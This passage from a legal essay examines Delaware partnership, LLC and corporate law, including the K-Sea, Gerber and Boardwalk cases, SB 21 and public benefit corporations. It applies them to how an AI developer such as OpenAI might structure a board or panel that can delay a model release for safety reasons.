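In *K-Sea*, a bank's opinion protected a general partner even though the independence of its conflicts committee looked doubtful. Potter Anderson's *In re K-Sea Transportation Partners L.P. Unitholders Litigation* reports that Kirby offered $329 million for K-Sea, of which $18 million would go to the general partner for its own units and its special rights to distributions. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2012) noted that shortly before the merger talks, the board had granted each of the committee's three independent directors 15,000 phantom units, awards whose value follows that of real units. The Supreme Court decided the case on the bank's opinion, so the phantom units did not affect the result. Investors complained that the bank had assessed only the price they would receive and not the $18 million. Business Law Today's *MLPs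 Take Center Stage in the DE Supreme Court* (2013) reports the court's answer that they had no reasonable contractual expectation of a separate assessment of the general partner's payment. The investors had also dropped any claim under the implied covenant.

Two weeks later, in *Gerber*, the court did consider such a claim. The partnership had bought a company from a Duncan affiliate in 2007 for units worth $1.1 billion. In 2009 it sold the company to another business Duncan controlled for about $100 million. The committee approved the sale, relying on a fairness opinion from Morgan Stanley. But the bank had assessed this sale together with another that closed the same day, and it expressly declined to say whether any part of the combined price was fair by itself. A merger in 2010 then extinguished the partnership's legal claims over the purchase and the sale. Morgan Stanley called the merger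 price fair without valuing those claims.

The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that Special Approval and the presumption defeated any claim that the general partner had breached its contractual duty of good faith. But it held that the implied covenant also governs how a general partner uses these procedures. Investors who bought units could hardly have expected the general partner to rely on an opinion that did not address what they were getting for the asset. The court said reliance would also fail for this reason if, for example, a controller hid information from the bank or bribed it, or if the bank skewed its valuation in the hope of future business. The ruling let the complaint go forward but did not find anyone liable. The covenant bound only the general partner, because no one else had signed the agreement. A nonprofit parent that never signs its developer's operating agreement would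 also be outside the covenant, although the court left open whether other parties could be liable for helping with a breach.

*Boardwalk Pipeline v. Bandera* was a dispute over a lawyer's opinion, with far more money at stake. Loews Corporation had taken Boardwalk public in 2005 to benefit from a federal policy on pipeline taxes. In case the policy changed, the partnership agreement let the general partner buy out the public investors at the average closing price over the previous 180 trading days. The general partner first had to obtain an opinion of counsel, "acceptable to the General Partner", that the partnership's tax status was reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge.

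*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Traynor, 2025) recounts what happened after the federal regulator proposed a policy change in March 2018. Boardwalk's preliminary assessment was that its rates would barely change. Loews nevertheless went to the lawyer who had drafted the buyout clause, by then a partner at Baker Botts, and his firm supplied the opinion. Loews also edited a Boardwalk press release to address the effect on revenues instead of rates. Another law firm, Skadden, advised that a holding company controlled by Loews could reasonably accept the opinion on the general partner's behalf. The day after the buyout closed, the regulator issued further rules, and Boardwalk's maximum rates were unaffected.

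After a trial, the Court of Chancery found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith, and awarded the investors almost $700 million. The Supreme Court reversed in 2022. Seitz held that the holding company had reasonably relied on Skadden's advice. The agreement therefore conclusively presumed good faith, and another clause excused the general partner from damages. The court did not decide whether the Baker Botts opinion was honest or whether the buyout breached the agreement. The Court of Chancery dismissed the remaining claims in 2024, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court held that the lower court had misunderstood the scope of the 2022 ruling, and sent the case back.

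A second opinion, on whether it was reasonable to accept the first, had thus eliminated the damages, at least for breach of contract. The founders of an AI developer should be wary of copying that arrangement, because a company could commission a favourable safety assessment, pay a law firm to call it acceptable, and then claim the protection of both.

### Recusal, tie-breakers and vetoes

When a member has a stake in a matter, recusal removes that member and leaves the rest of the body to decide. Either the member or the others may judge whether the stake is serious enough. The committee stays validly composed if it still has enough unconflicted members. In *Gerber*, committee member Edwin Smith withdrew from all the committee's work in July 2010 because of conflicts over the expected merger, and the board appointed a replacement the next month. The merger was still challenged because of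 problems with the opinion the committee relied on.

A tie-breaker applies when a body splits evenly or two bodies disagree. The agreement names a person, such as the chair or an outside expert, whose vote settles the matter, and it may set a standard for that vote or leave the person free to decide. A tie-breaker ensures a decision but does not shield anyone from liability unless the agreement adds that. *Boardwalk* illustrates why drafters have to name the right person. The agreement in that case required an opinion acceptable to the general partner but did not say who would accept it on the general partner's behalf. One candidate was a board with four independent directors and four Loews insiders, which might have split evenly. The other was the holding company, whose board Loews insiders controlled. Loews used the holding company. The Court of Chancery thought this was the wrong choice,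 but the Supreme Court disagreed, so no independent director had to agree to the buyout.

A veto lets a named person or body block an action by refusing consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this kind of power over releases. The agreement that creates a veto lists the actions that need consent, and the holder can refuse for any reason unless the agreement sets a standard. If the company goes ahead despite a refusal, it breaches the agreement, and a court can order it to stop. Unlike a safe harbour, which protects the person who takes an action, a veto protects those the action would harm.

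### The statutory safe harbours for corporations

Directors of a corporation cannot contract out of their duties as freely as the managers of a partnership can, but they do have the safe harbours mentioned earlier, which section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law provides for transactions in which a director, an officer or a controlling stockholder has a conflict. Senate Bill 21 rewrote that section on March 25, 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says observers widely viewed the bill as an effort to win back companies that were considering leaving Delaware after recent court decisions. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) names one of these decisions, *In re Match Group*, which had widened entire fairness review of deals with controlling stockholders.

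The courts used to require approval from both an independent committee and the minority stockholders, but either one is now enough for most deals, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. Skadden advises companies to make sure the committee is informed as well as disinterested. A controller that deceived the committee or the voters, as Dieckman alleged, would therefore probably lose the statutory protection too.

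The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, rejecting a stockholder's claim that it violated the state's constitution. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the bill's safe harbours do not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's powers of equity, and that the legislature could eliminate claims that arose before it passed the bill. Stockholders therefore cannot count on a conflicted deal being judged by the rules in force when it took place.

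### Why a release decision does not fit

Section 144 assumes a transaction with another party, so it doesn't apply to the choice of a release date. The clause from the pipeline partnership is broader, since it covers any "course of action" in which the general partner or an affiliate has a potential conflict, but copying it would subject a decision to delay a release to scrutiny that a decision to go ahead would escape. If the nonprofit parent tells the manager to wait three months, investors can argue that the parent's mission conflicts with their financial interest, which triggers the clause. If the parent lets the release go ahead, no one inside the company has an obvious conflict, so nothing triggers it.

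Apart from the committee, the safe harbors would not help the parent much with a delay either. Unaffiliated investors would be voting on whether to give up their share of $4 billion. A delay has no market terms to match, and it would be hard to show that it was fair to the partnership if the benefit went mostly to the public.

Recusal may leave few or no directors to decide. If six of a board's seven directors own stock, removing them leaves one person. OpenAI's early structure reserved certain votes for directors without financial stakes, which works only if the board has enough of them. The usual tests of independence don't help, because they concern ties to the general partner or the controller, and a director can pass them and still have most of his or her savings in the company. The conflict is between two aims of the company, and one person may hold both. Even directors with no stock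 may favour release, because they believe that revenue pays for safety research or because they have worked towards the launch for a year.

A fairness opinion compares a price with the asset's value, which banks have established methods for estimating. Evaluators have no comparable method for judging whether a two-point reduction in the probability of a disaster justifies a three-month delay. They can report which tests the staff ran, what the model did in them and which safeguards failed. If they also declare the model "safe", their report may fail to address the question at issue, as the opinion in *Gerber* did, particularly if the staff are worried about something the tests did not cover.

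The most serious difficulty is that a director who wants to release a model does not need a safe harbour. A self-dealing controller seeks approval because a court might otherwise review the deal for entire fairness, including its price. A board that chooses a release date is already protected by the business judgment rule, and a manager with a full waiver of fiduciary duties has even more protection. Both could safely ignore a safety procedure that only offered them extra protection. The procedure therefore has to forbid the release until someone has approved it.

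### A clause for the three-month delay

The following invented clause combines a veto with some lessons from the partnership cases. It assumes the developer is an LLC whose manager belongs to a nonprofit parent.

> (1) At least 45 days before a planned release, the Manager shall give the head of safety and every director the results of all safety tests. Within 15 days, the head of safety or any two directors may object. The objection must name a serious harm to people outside the Company, the further tests or safeguards needed, and the time they will take, up to 120 days. A test result above a limit in Schedule A counts as an objection seeking a 90-day delay. A second objection to the same model requires new evidence. (2) A Release Panel of three decides the objection by majority vote. During their terms and for two years before and after, members may not work for the Company or its affiliates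 or hold a financial interest in them. The parent appoints members for fixed terms of five years. A member with any other conflict steps aside for an alternate named in Schedule B, who must meet the same conditions. (3) The Panel shall hear the objector and the Manager. It shall also obtain a report from an outside evaluator it chooses, who shall test the version the Manager plans to release and address the harm named in the objection. (4) The Panel shall order the delay unless it finds, with written reasons, that the delay is unlikely to materially reduce the risk of that harm. It shall disregard lost revenue. (5) The Panel shall decide within 30 days of the objection, and the Manager shall not release the model before it does. If the Panel reaches no decision in that time, the delay takes effect as if the Panel had ordered it. (6) Nobody is liable to the Members for a delay under this clause.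 An approval is void if the Manager, or anyone who controls it, withheld or misstated information that could have changed the Panel's decision.

For a release planned for June 1, the manager must hand over the test results by April 17, the safety staff have until May 2 to request their three-month delay, and the panel has until June 1 to answer. If the panel rejects the objection, the launch goes ahead on schedule. If it agrees with the staff or cannot decide, the model comes out at the end of August. If the panel's 30 days began only on the launch date, even a mistaken objection would cost about $1.3 billion, at $4 billion for three months, and managers would press the staff not to object.

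The main difference from the partnership clauses is that the trigger does not depend on anyone's financial interest. Someone usually has to object, and a head of safety who fears dismissal may stay silent, so two directors can also object, and a bad enough test result counts as an objection by itself. The company could still avoid Schedule A by not running the tests it lists, so the schedule would also have to require those tests. The clause needs a definition of release that covers early access for selected customers. It also needs a rule for models that the company keeps modifying until the last week, because otherwise the evaluator may test one version and the company may sell another.

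The rule on who may join the panel is deliberately mechanical. A court can establish from a share register or an employment contract that a member broke the two-year rule, much as five days on a disqualifying board settled the question in *Dieckman*. A requirement of "independent judgment" would invite argument about personality and friendship. The mechanical rule does, however, exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. It also does not stop a parent that prefers revenue to safety from appointing panel members who agree. Fixed terms only make it harder for the parent to replace them during a dispute.

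Founders would probably disagree most about paragraph 4. The first section's invented figures put the possible damage at $500 billion, so a delay that costs $4 billion is worthwhile, counting everyone's interests, if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 0.8 percentage points. If it lowers the probability by two points, both a panel that weighed costs against benefits and a panel that disregarded revenue under paragraph 4 would order the delay. If it lowers the probability by half a point, the benefit is $2.5 billion. The first panel would then allow the release, while the second would order the delay if it thought half a point material.

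Present tests cannot reliably distinguish half a point from two points, so the burden of proof is likely to matter more than the formula. The draft places that burden on those who want to release. Some of the resulting delays will not be worth their cost, but the 120-day limit caps that cost at about $5.3 billion per delay. If the panel also weighed revenue, as an investor might reasonably prefer, the objector would need to produce numbers that nobody has, and a manager who disputed them would usually win.

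The manager's best argument to the panel would be that a less careful rival is about to release a similar model, so the harm may occur anyway and a delay would achieve little. Paragraph 4 lets the panel consider this because it concerns risk, not revenue. But every developer can make the argument about every release. The panel would hardly ever order a delay if it accepted the argument without evidence of what the rival was about to do and of whether a delay would make a difference. Founders could exclude the argument altogether and accept that some delays will be pointless.

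The draft relies on an outside evaluator for evidence but does not presume that anyone who follows the evaluator's report acted properly. Under a presumption like the one in *K-Sea*, one favourable report would have ended the inquiry. The draft requires the report to address the named harm in the version on sale because the bank in *Gerber* assessed a different package from the one in dispute. An evaluator who hopes for more work from the company has the same motive to please it as a bank does, so the panel needs its own budget and the power to choose the evaluator.

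The default matters because a model with a launch date and signed customers tends to go out unless somebody stops it, whereas a merger does not happen without approval. If the panel's silence meant consent, a manager could get a model released by producing documents slowly. Under the draft, a slow manager only prolongs the wait, although an opponent of the release could also try to stall the panel.

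Paragraph 6 protects the manager and the parent from investors who resent the delay, but it does not protect a release they obtained by misleading the panel. The paragraph is much easier to use before a release than after one. If the panel learns in May that the manager withheld a test result, the approval is void and a court can still forbid the launch. If the panel doesn't learn this until September, the breach is just as clear, but customers already have the model and the investors have already earned the $4 billion.

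## OpenAI's partnership and LLC agreements, 2019 to 2025

From March 2019 to October 2025, OpenAI ran its business under agreements that ranked a nonprofit's mission above investors' returns. The agreements had clauses similar to several of the invented ones discussed so far, but nothing in their public text resembles the release panel.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership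 it called a "capped-profit" company, which would cap investors' returns and remain under the nonprofit's control.

### Who controlled the business and who owned it

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner of OpenAI LP. The nonprofit's directors could therefore run the partnership even if the nonprofit did not own most of it.

In December 2022 OpenAI formed a new company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and moved the investors' interests from the partnership into it, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an online digest of court filings. OpenAI GP became the manager of OpenAI Global, which had two members, Microsoft and a holding company. Employees held their interests further up the ownership chain, through Aestas, LLC, which OpenAI GP also managed. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI Global was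 50% or less.

Not For Private Gain (2025) points out in a second letter that this gave the nonprofit more direct control than a majority stockholder has, because OpenAI GP could manage the business itself. The chain was awkward in one respect, though, because the nonprofit's board had to supervise Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive while he was also the chief executive of OpenAI GP.

Microsoft invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2024, and Aprill and colleagues put its share of OpenAI Global at 49%. Microsoft never had a seat on the nonprofit's board. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that Microsoft had a nonvoting board observer for less than a year, until July 2024, and that the observer did not attend any part of a meeting that could create a conflict of interest. OpenAI concluded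 that Microsoft had never controlled it.

Microsoft also had influence beyond votes on the board, through commercial agreements that gave it rights over cloud computing, the building of OpenAI's supercomputers and the commercial use of OpenAI's technology. An operating agreement can limit what Microsoft may demand as a member, but it does much less to limit Microsoft's bargaining power as the supplier of the computers that OpenAI needed. The nonprofit's board had strong leverage of its own, since Microsoft's licences would end once the board determined that OpenAI had achieved AGI, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains.

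### What investors and employees signed

Investors and employees who received interests in OpenAI LP signed paperwork that opened with a notice in a large purple box. According to the notice, the partnership existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and the general partner's duty to that mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter came before any obligation to make a profit. The Charter is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter. In its announcement, OpenAI said that everyone who signed agreed to put this duty first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

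The rest of the notice warned that the partnership might never make a profit and that the general partner had no obligation to make one. The general partner could put all of the cash flow into research, development and related expenses "without any obligation to the Limited Partners." It could therefore pay investors nothing for as long as it chose, even if OpenAI became very profitable. Carl Icahn's partnership agreement gave his general partner discretion over distributions without clearly overriding its duty of loyalty. OpenAI's notice was clearer because it explicitly put the general partner's duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

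It was still not a full waiver of fiduciary duties. If OpenAI GP had sold the partnership's technology cheaply to a company that one of its officers owned, the investors could have complained of disloyalty without claiming any right to a profit, unless another clause in the agreement prevented it. OpenAI described advancing the Charter as the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation", which suggests that some secondary ones remained.

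According to the nonprofit's tax return, the partnership also had to put charitable purposes ahead of maximising the other participants' profits, avoid activities that would endanger the nonprofit's tax exemption, and deal with the nonprofit at arm's length or on terms more favourable to it. Aprill and colleagues cite a federal appeals court's presumption that a partnership between a charity and private investors mainly serves charitable purposes if the charity retains control. OpenAI therefore had a tax reason, separate from any safety concerns, to put the mission first.

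### The later wording, and what is public

In the LLC agreement, OpenAI kept the notice almost word for word but changed who owed the duty. The partnership agreement gave priority to "the General Partner's duty" to the mission, while the LLC agreement gave priority to "the Company's duty". The change could matter in court, though it may have been only a drafting cleanup. The general partner makes the decisions and is the party that investors would sue, so the older wording directly changed what the decision-maker had to do. The newer wording assigns the duty to the company, which does not obviously change what the company's manager owes the members.

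An investor in OpenAI Global could therefore have argued that OpenAI GP still owed an ordinary duty of loyalty, citing Delaware judges who insist that waivers be plain. The argument would probably have failed, since the members had also agreed that the company could reinvest everything. Not For Private Gain goes a little too far in treating the LLC notice as proof that the agreement had rewritten fiduciary duties to match the nonprofit's. That was very likely the intention, but the sentence it quotes concerns only the company.

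The LLC agreement also warned investors more bluntly that they could lose their entire investment and should think of it "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

Both notices referred readers to section 6.4 for the details, which a court would need. When Not For Private Gain wrote in May 2025, the full agreement for OpenAI Global was not public. The best substitute is a public extract from OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for the employees' vehicle. The extract has the same notice on its first page, but it omits section 6.4 and mostly covers how members transfer or lose their interests. Altman signed this version for the manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members, so employees accepted the 2023 wording without signing it individually.

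### The profit cap

OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the same stake would have earned $1.5 billion without the cap, the other $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also held its own capped stake, which it received in exchange for the assets it transferred to the business in 2019.

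OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later rounds to get lower multiples. The figures for Microsoft that Ithildin collects from the filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fit that plan:

| Microsoft's investment | Cap on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

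TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* gives a far higher cap of $500 billion for the first $1 billion, citing a filing by Musk's lawyers. Ithildin's sources for the lower figure include a judge's order from January 2026, which seems more authoritative.

If the 20% increases in the 2023 cap compound, $60 billion doubles in about four years, so in the long run the cap limited Microsoft to a generous annual rate of growth rather than a fixed sum. The same order put the partnership's caps at more than $250 billion in total, all of which the business would have had to pay out before the nonprofit collected any excess.

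The cap gives investors more reason to favor caution only when the potential profits are enormous. An investor well below the cap gains from each additional dollar of profit just as a stockholder would, and has the same reason to resent a delay. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to make the $10 million investment worth $1 billion, while a reckless plan has an even chance of making it worth $10 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $5 billion on average, and an investor who cares only about the average would choose it. With the cap, which limits the return to $1 billion, the reckless plan is worth $500 million on average, so the same investor would choose the cautious one.

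In this example, the nonprofit's financial interest, unlike the investor's, favors the reckless plan. The nonprofit receives any returns above the investor's cap, which average $4.5 billion under the reckless plan and are zero under the cautious one. Only its mission would give it a reason to choose caution. OpenAI justified the cap as a way to share wealth, so that most of the value it created would benefit everyone.

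### Which directors could vote

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with stakes had to abstain whenever the nonprofit's mission might conflict with what was good for the limited partners, and OpenAI counted every payout to investors or employees as such a case. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them employees. At most three directors could have held stakes, so at least five could have voted on a conflict, and three of those five would have made a majority.

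This rule suited safety decisions better than the safe harbours for conflicted deals, because it covered conflicts between profit and the mission.

OpenAI's limit on conflicted directors covered only financial stakes in the partnership. According to Ithildin's summary of the complaint in Musk's lawsuit, Reid Hoffman had been a Microsoft director since 2017 and sat on the nonprofit's board from March 2019 to February 2023. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Hoffman owed Microsoft a duty of loyalty as its director, but the limit did not cover that duty because it was not a financial stake in OpenAI LP. His charitable foundation had also invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's announcement left it unclear whether that counted as a stake. If it did, and if all three employees on the board also held stakes, half of the board would have been conflicted, breaking OpenAI's rule that conflicted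 directors be a minority.

OpenAI also did not say who would judge whether a decision involved a conflict. It did not specify whether the rule was in the partnership agreement or the nonprofit's bylaws, which matters because a board can often amend its bylaws by itself.

### A safeguard or a disclaimer

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its mission. He cited the nonprofit's control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority and the caps on profit, and added that the nonprofit would govern any AGI. Not For Private Gain later cited his testimony in opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, and argued that the parts of this structure reinforced one another. The business had to put the mission first by contract. The board that controlled it had the same duty under charity law, which the attorneys general of California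 and Delaware could enforce. Investors had accepted all this before investing. On this view, it was the strongest arrangement an AI developer had yet tried. A group of former employees called it a "fundamental safeguard" in a court filing.

A sceptic could argue that, apart from ranking the mission above profit, the notice's operative terms only release the company from obligations to investors. The notice stood at the front of an investment document, and in the Aestas agreement the warnings required by securities law follow directly below it. Its terms would let the company reinvest in a larger data centre to speed up the next launch as readily as in three more months of safety tests. Any fast-growing company would like its investors to give up their claim to distributions, and OpenAI justified this concession as a benefit to humanity. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI said that investors "were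 clearly notified" of these terms.

The agreements' public terms did not define a safety decision, set a test for when the mission required a delay, or give anyone outside the company a contractual right to one. The most specific safety commitment was in the Charter, which the notice incorporated by reference. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The 2019 announcement added that OpenAI was willing to merge with such an organisation even if investors received nothing. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and close enough to AGI, and the promise did not address when to release a particular model.

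The Charter also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A director who favours a release can cite this line in good conscience as a reason not to wait. OpenAI relied on the same line in 2025 when it told the attorney general why it needed more capital.

The agreements did remove the investors' main legal objection to a cautious decision. For a board already inclined to be cautious, that may have been enough. But it meant that caution depended almost entirely on who sat on the board and whether they could enforce their decisions, which the events of November 2023 would test. The terms would also last only as long as OpenAI wanted to keep them. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure, and in February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan that included removing the nonprofit "from formal control". The plan that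 OpenAI carried out in October 2025, after investors had made new money conditional on a change, kept the nonprofit in control but replaced the LLC with a public benefit corporation and abolished the caps.

Musk's lawsuit might have produced a ruling on some of this, because he claimed that OpenAI's move into profit-making had betrayed its charitable purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late, which left the merits undecided.

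### The three-month delay under OpenAI's terms

If OpenAI Global had faced the decision on the three-month delay in 2023, and the nonprofit's board had wanted to wait, the board could have had OpenAI GP order the delay. The investors would have had almost no case, since they had agreed that the company might never make a profit, and the directors could safely have recorded their real reason in the minutes. Any directors with stakes would have had to abstain, because a delay plainly sets the investors' interests against the mission.

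None of the public terms would have stopped the managers from releasing on schedule. Those terms did not require them to bring a release to the board, and the voting rule applied only if the board voted. Even if the safety staff had brought their request to the board, the directors without stakes could have refused it on the ground that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge.

The investors would have had no motive to challenge the release, the public would have had no right to, and the attorneys general could have questioned the nonprofit's directors only under charity law. The only other possible challengers were the employees. They were members of Aestas, whose agreement contained the same duty to the mission, and some of them worked on safety. A head of safety who held units could at least have tried to argue that the early release broke that duty.

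Under the Aestas agreement, the company could require employees to withdraw as members once their jobs ended. Withdrawn members had no vote and no right to see the company's records. They had 60 days to sign a general release of claims about everything that had happened up to that point, with a few exceptions for matters such as unpaid distributions. If they did not sign, they lost all their units, including vested ones. A head of safety who was dismissed after objecting to a model's release would therefore have had 60 days to choose between keeping any legal claims over the dismissal and keeping the equity.

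## What a corporation's charter can and cannot change

The public benefit corporation that replaced OpenAI's LLC in October 2025 can issue ordinary stock, which most investors prefer because they already know its standard terms, whereas every LLC agreement is different and has to be read. A partnership can list its units on a stock exchange, as the pipeline businesses did, but federal tax law mostly reserves the advantages of a listed partnership for businesses of that sort. An AI developer that wants a listing therefore has little reason to avoid the corporate form, although its founders then lose some of their freedom to decide whose interests the people in control must serve.

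Suppose the hypothetical developer converts from an LLC into a Delaware corporation. The nonprofit parent keeps control through a special class of stock, and the outside investors receive common stock. The old operating agreement provided that neither the manager nor the parent owed the investors any fiduciary duty. The founders cannot simply copy that sentence into the charter. Section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter define and limit the powers of directors and stockholders, but only by provisions "not contrary to the laws of this State". The statute has no equivalent of section 18-1101(c), which lets an LLC eliminate the duty of loyalty, though it does offer some narrower permissions.

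### What founders can put in the charter

Section 102(b)(7) allows a charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, as Meta's does. A charter can also excuse officers, except when the claim belongs to the company itself. If the developer's directors refuse the three-month delay after only skimming the safety report, the investors cannot recover damages from them. The clause does not cover disloyalty, so the investors could still recover from a director who voted for the delay because a rival was paying her. As with the exculpation clause in *Feeley*, the duty of care itself survives, so a court can enforce it by injunction.

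A corporation can also use its charter to give up business opportunities. A director who finds a deal the company would want usually has to offer it to the company first. Section 122(17) of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows the charter or the board to renounce the company's interest in specified opportunities or classes of opportunity. This suits investors who back several AI developers and want a representative on more than one board. It could also help a nonprofit parent that planned to supply safety tools to rival developers. If the charter renounced that line of business, investors could not later complain that the parent had taken it from them. The clause would not let the parent give away the developer's own models, which the company already owns.

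Founders have much more freedom over votes. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a corporation issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Section 141(d), in the *Directors and Officers* subchapter, lets the charter give one class the right to elect particular directors and give a director more than one vote. Suppose the parent's class elects one of seven directors, and the charter gives that director seven votes on whether to release a model and one vote on everything else. The other six directors have one vote each, so the parent's director can outvote them all on a release. Under section 141(k), only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, so the investors could not vote the parent's director out for being too cautious.

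Section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of the company, also lets a charter give some of the board's powers to other people. A charter could therefore provide for the hypothetical release panel. Section 102(d) lets most charter terms depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body", so the charter could forbid a release until a named evaluator had certified the tests.

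However, section 141(a) transfers the board's "powers and duties" together. In an LLC, the founders could tell the panel to disregard lost revenue and also free the panel's members from any duty to the investors. In an ordinary corporation, panel members who took over the board's power to release models would probably also take on the directors' duty of loyalty. They would owe that duty to the stockholders, even though the charter required them to disregard lost revenue. A judge might resolve the conflict in favour of the charter, since the investors accepted it when they bought their stock, but the founders could not count on that. Section 102(b)(7) lets the charter excuse carelessness by panel members on the same terms as carelessness by directors, but not disloyalty.

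A committee of directors is easier to set up. Section 141(c) lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, so a safety committee could decide on releases without a change to the charter. But a board that creates a committee by resolution can ordinarily dissolve it the same way, and could do so soon after the committee first refuses a launch.

### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

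Founders who want to let directors openly favour safety can form a public benefit corporation. The ordinary corporation statute still applies to it, except where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets special rules.

The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362(b) defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a "reduction of negative effects", on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Making a dangerous technology less dangerous clearly qualifies, so the hypothetical developer could name "the safe development of AI".

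Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the public benefit named in the company's charter with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects. If an AI developer's models could cause a disaster, those people might include most of the world's population.

The statute does not rank or weight the three interests, and it has no rule for cases in which the public benefit conflicts with the stockholders' returns. In this respect it protects safety less than OpenAI's old notice to investors, which put the mission first. Founders might try to add a ranking to the charter, as OpenAI has done for safety and security issues. An investor could object that the ranking is contrary to section 365(a), because directors cannot balance an interest that the charter forbids them to consider. The founders could reply that the section requires the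 board to balance the interests in managing the company as a whole, not in every decision. The section's reference to "the business and affairs" of the company slightly supports the founders but does not settle the matter.

Under Section 365(b), directors who do the balancing satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This resembles the business judgment rule, but it also covers decisions that directors openly make for the benefit of someone other than the stockholders. As in an ordinary corporation, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

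Section 365(c) adds that if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, unless the charter provides otherwise. With the usual exculpation clause, such a director would therefore pay no damages for neglecting safety. Founders could write the charter to make directors personally liable for failing to balance. Directors would then take the duty more seriously, but they could also be sued by investors who thought they had given safety too much weight, and that risk would deter most sensible candidates.

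Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. If criminals use the developer's model to shut down a hospital, the board had to weigh the patients' interests, but the patients cannot sue the directors for weighing those interests badly, because only stockholders with a large enough holding can.

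The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, so a developer could measure itself by the number of safety papers it publishes and report excellent progress. Section 366 lets the charter require more, including a public report and the use of a third party's standard. A developer serious about this reporting could have an outside evaluator set the standard, which would at least make a poor record harder to hide.

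### The three-month delay before a PBC's board

Suppose the safety staff ask the developer's board to wait, using the same figures as before. Waiting would cost $4 billion in revenue and cut the risk by two percentage points, which is worth $10 billion to the world. The directors vote to wait, and record in the minutes that the company will never recover the money and that they are waiting because the public's safety is worth more. Under the craigslist decision, this admission would be dangerous in an ordinary corporation, but in a PBC it fairly describes the board's job. Investors would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would give up $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, and they would almost certainly fail.

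Suppose the same directors hear the same evidence and vote to release. According to the minutes, they doubt the estimate of two points, they think customers will benefit from the model, and they consider $4 billion a lot to take from the stockholders. Section 365(b) protects this decision too. The directors do not have to accept the safety staff's figures, and even if they accept them, the statute does not require them to give a dollar of harm to the public the same weight as a dollar of profit.

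Directors lose the protection in extreme cases. Suppose a one-week delay would cost $10 million and lower the risk of the same disaster by ten percentage points. The delay would be worth $50 billion to the world, and it would be hard to find a person of sound judgment who would refuse it. Directors would also lose the protection if they declined to look at the safety staff's evidence. But real disputes about releases tend to involve uncertain risks and reasonable arguments for going ahead, and in such cases the directors of a PBC may lawfully choose either course.

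### Contracts that give someone else a veto

A company can also limit its board by contract. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, just before it went public in 2014. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (Davis, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company needed his consent for 18 categories of action, including issuing preferred stock and taking on more than $20 million of debt. Other terms covered the board's size and membership and gave his designees a majority on every committee. Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* adds that he could select a majority of the directors. Almost nine years later, a pension fund that owned company stock sued to invalidate the agreement.

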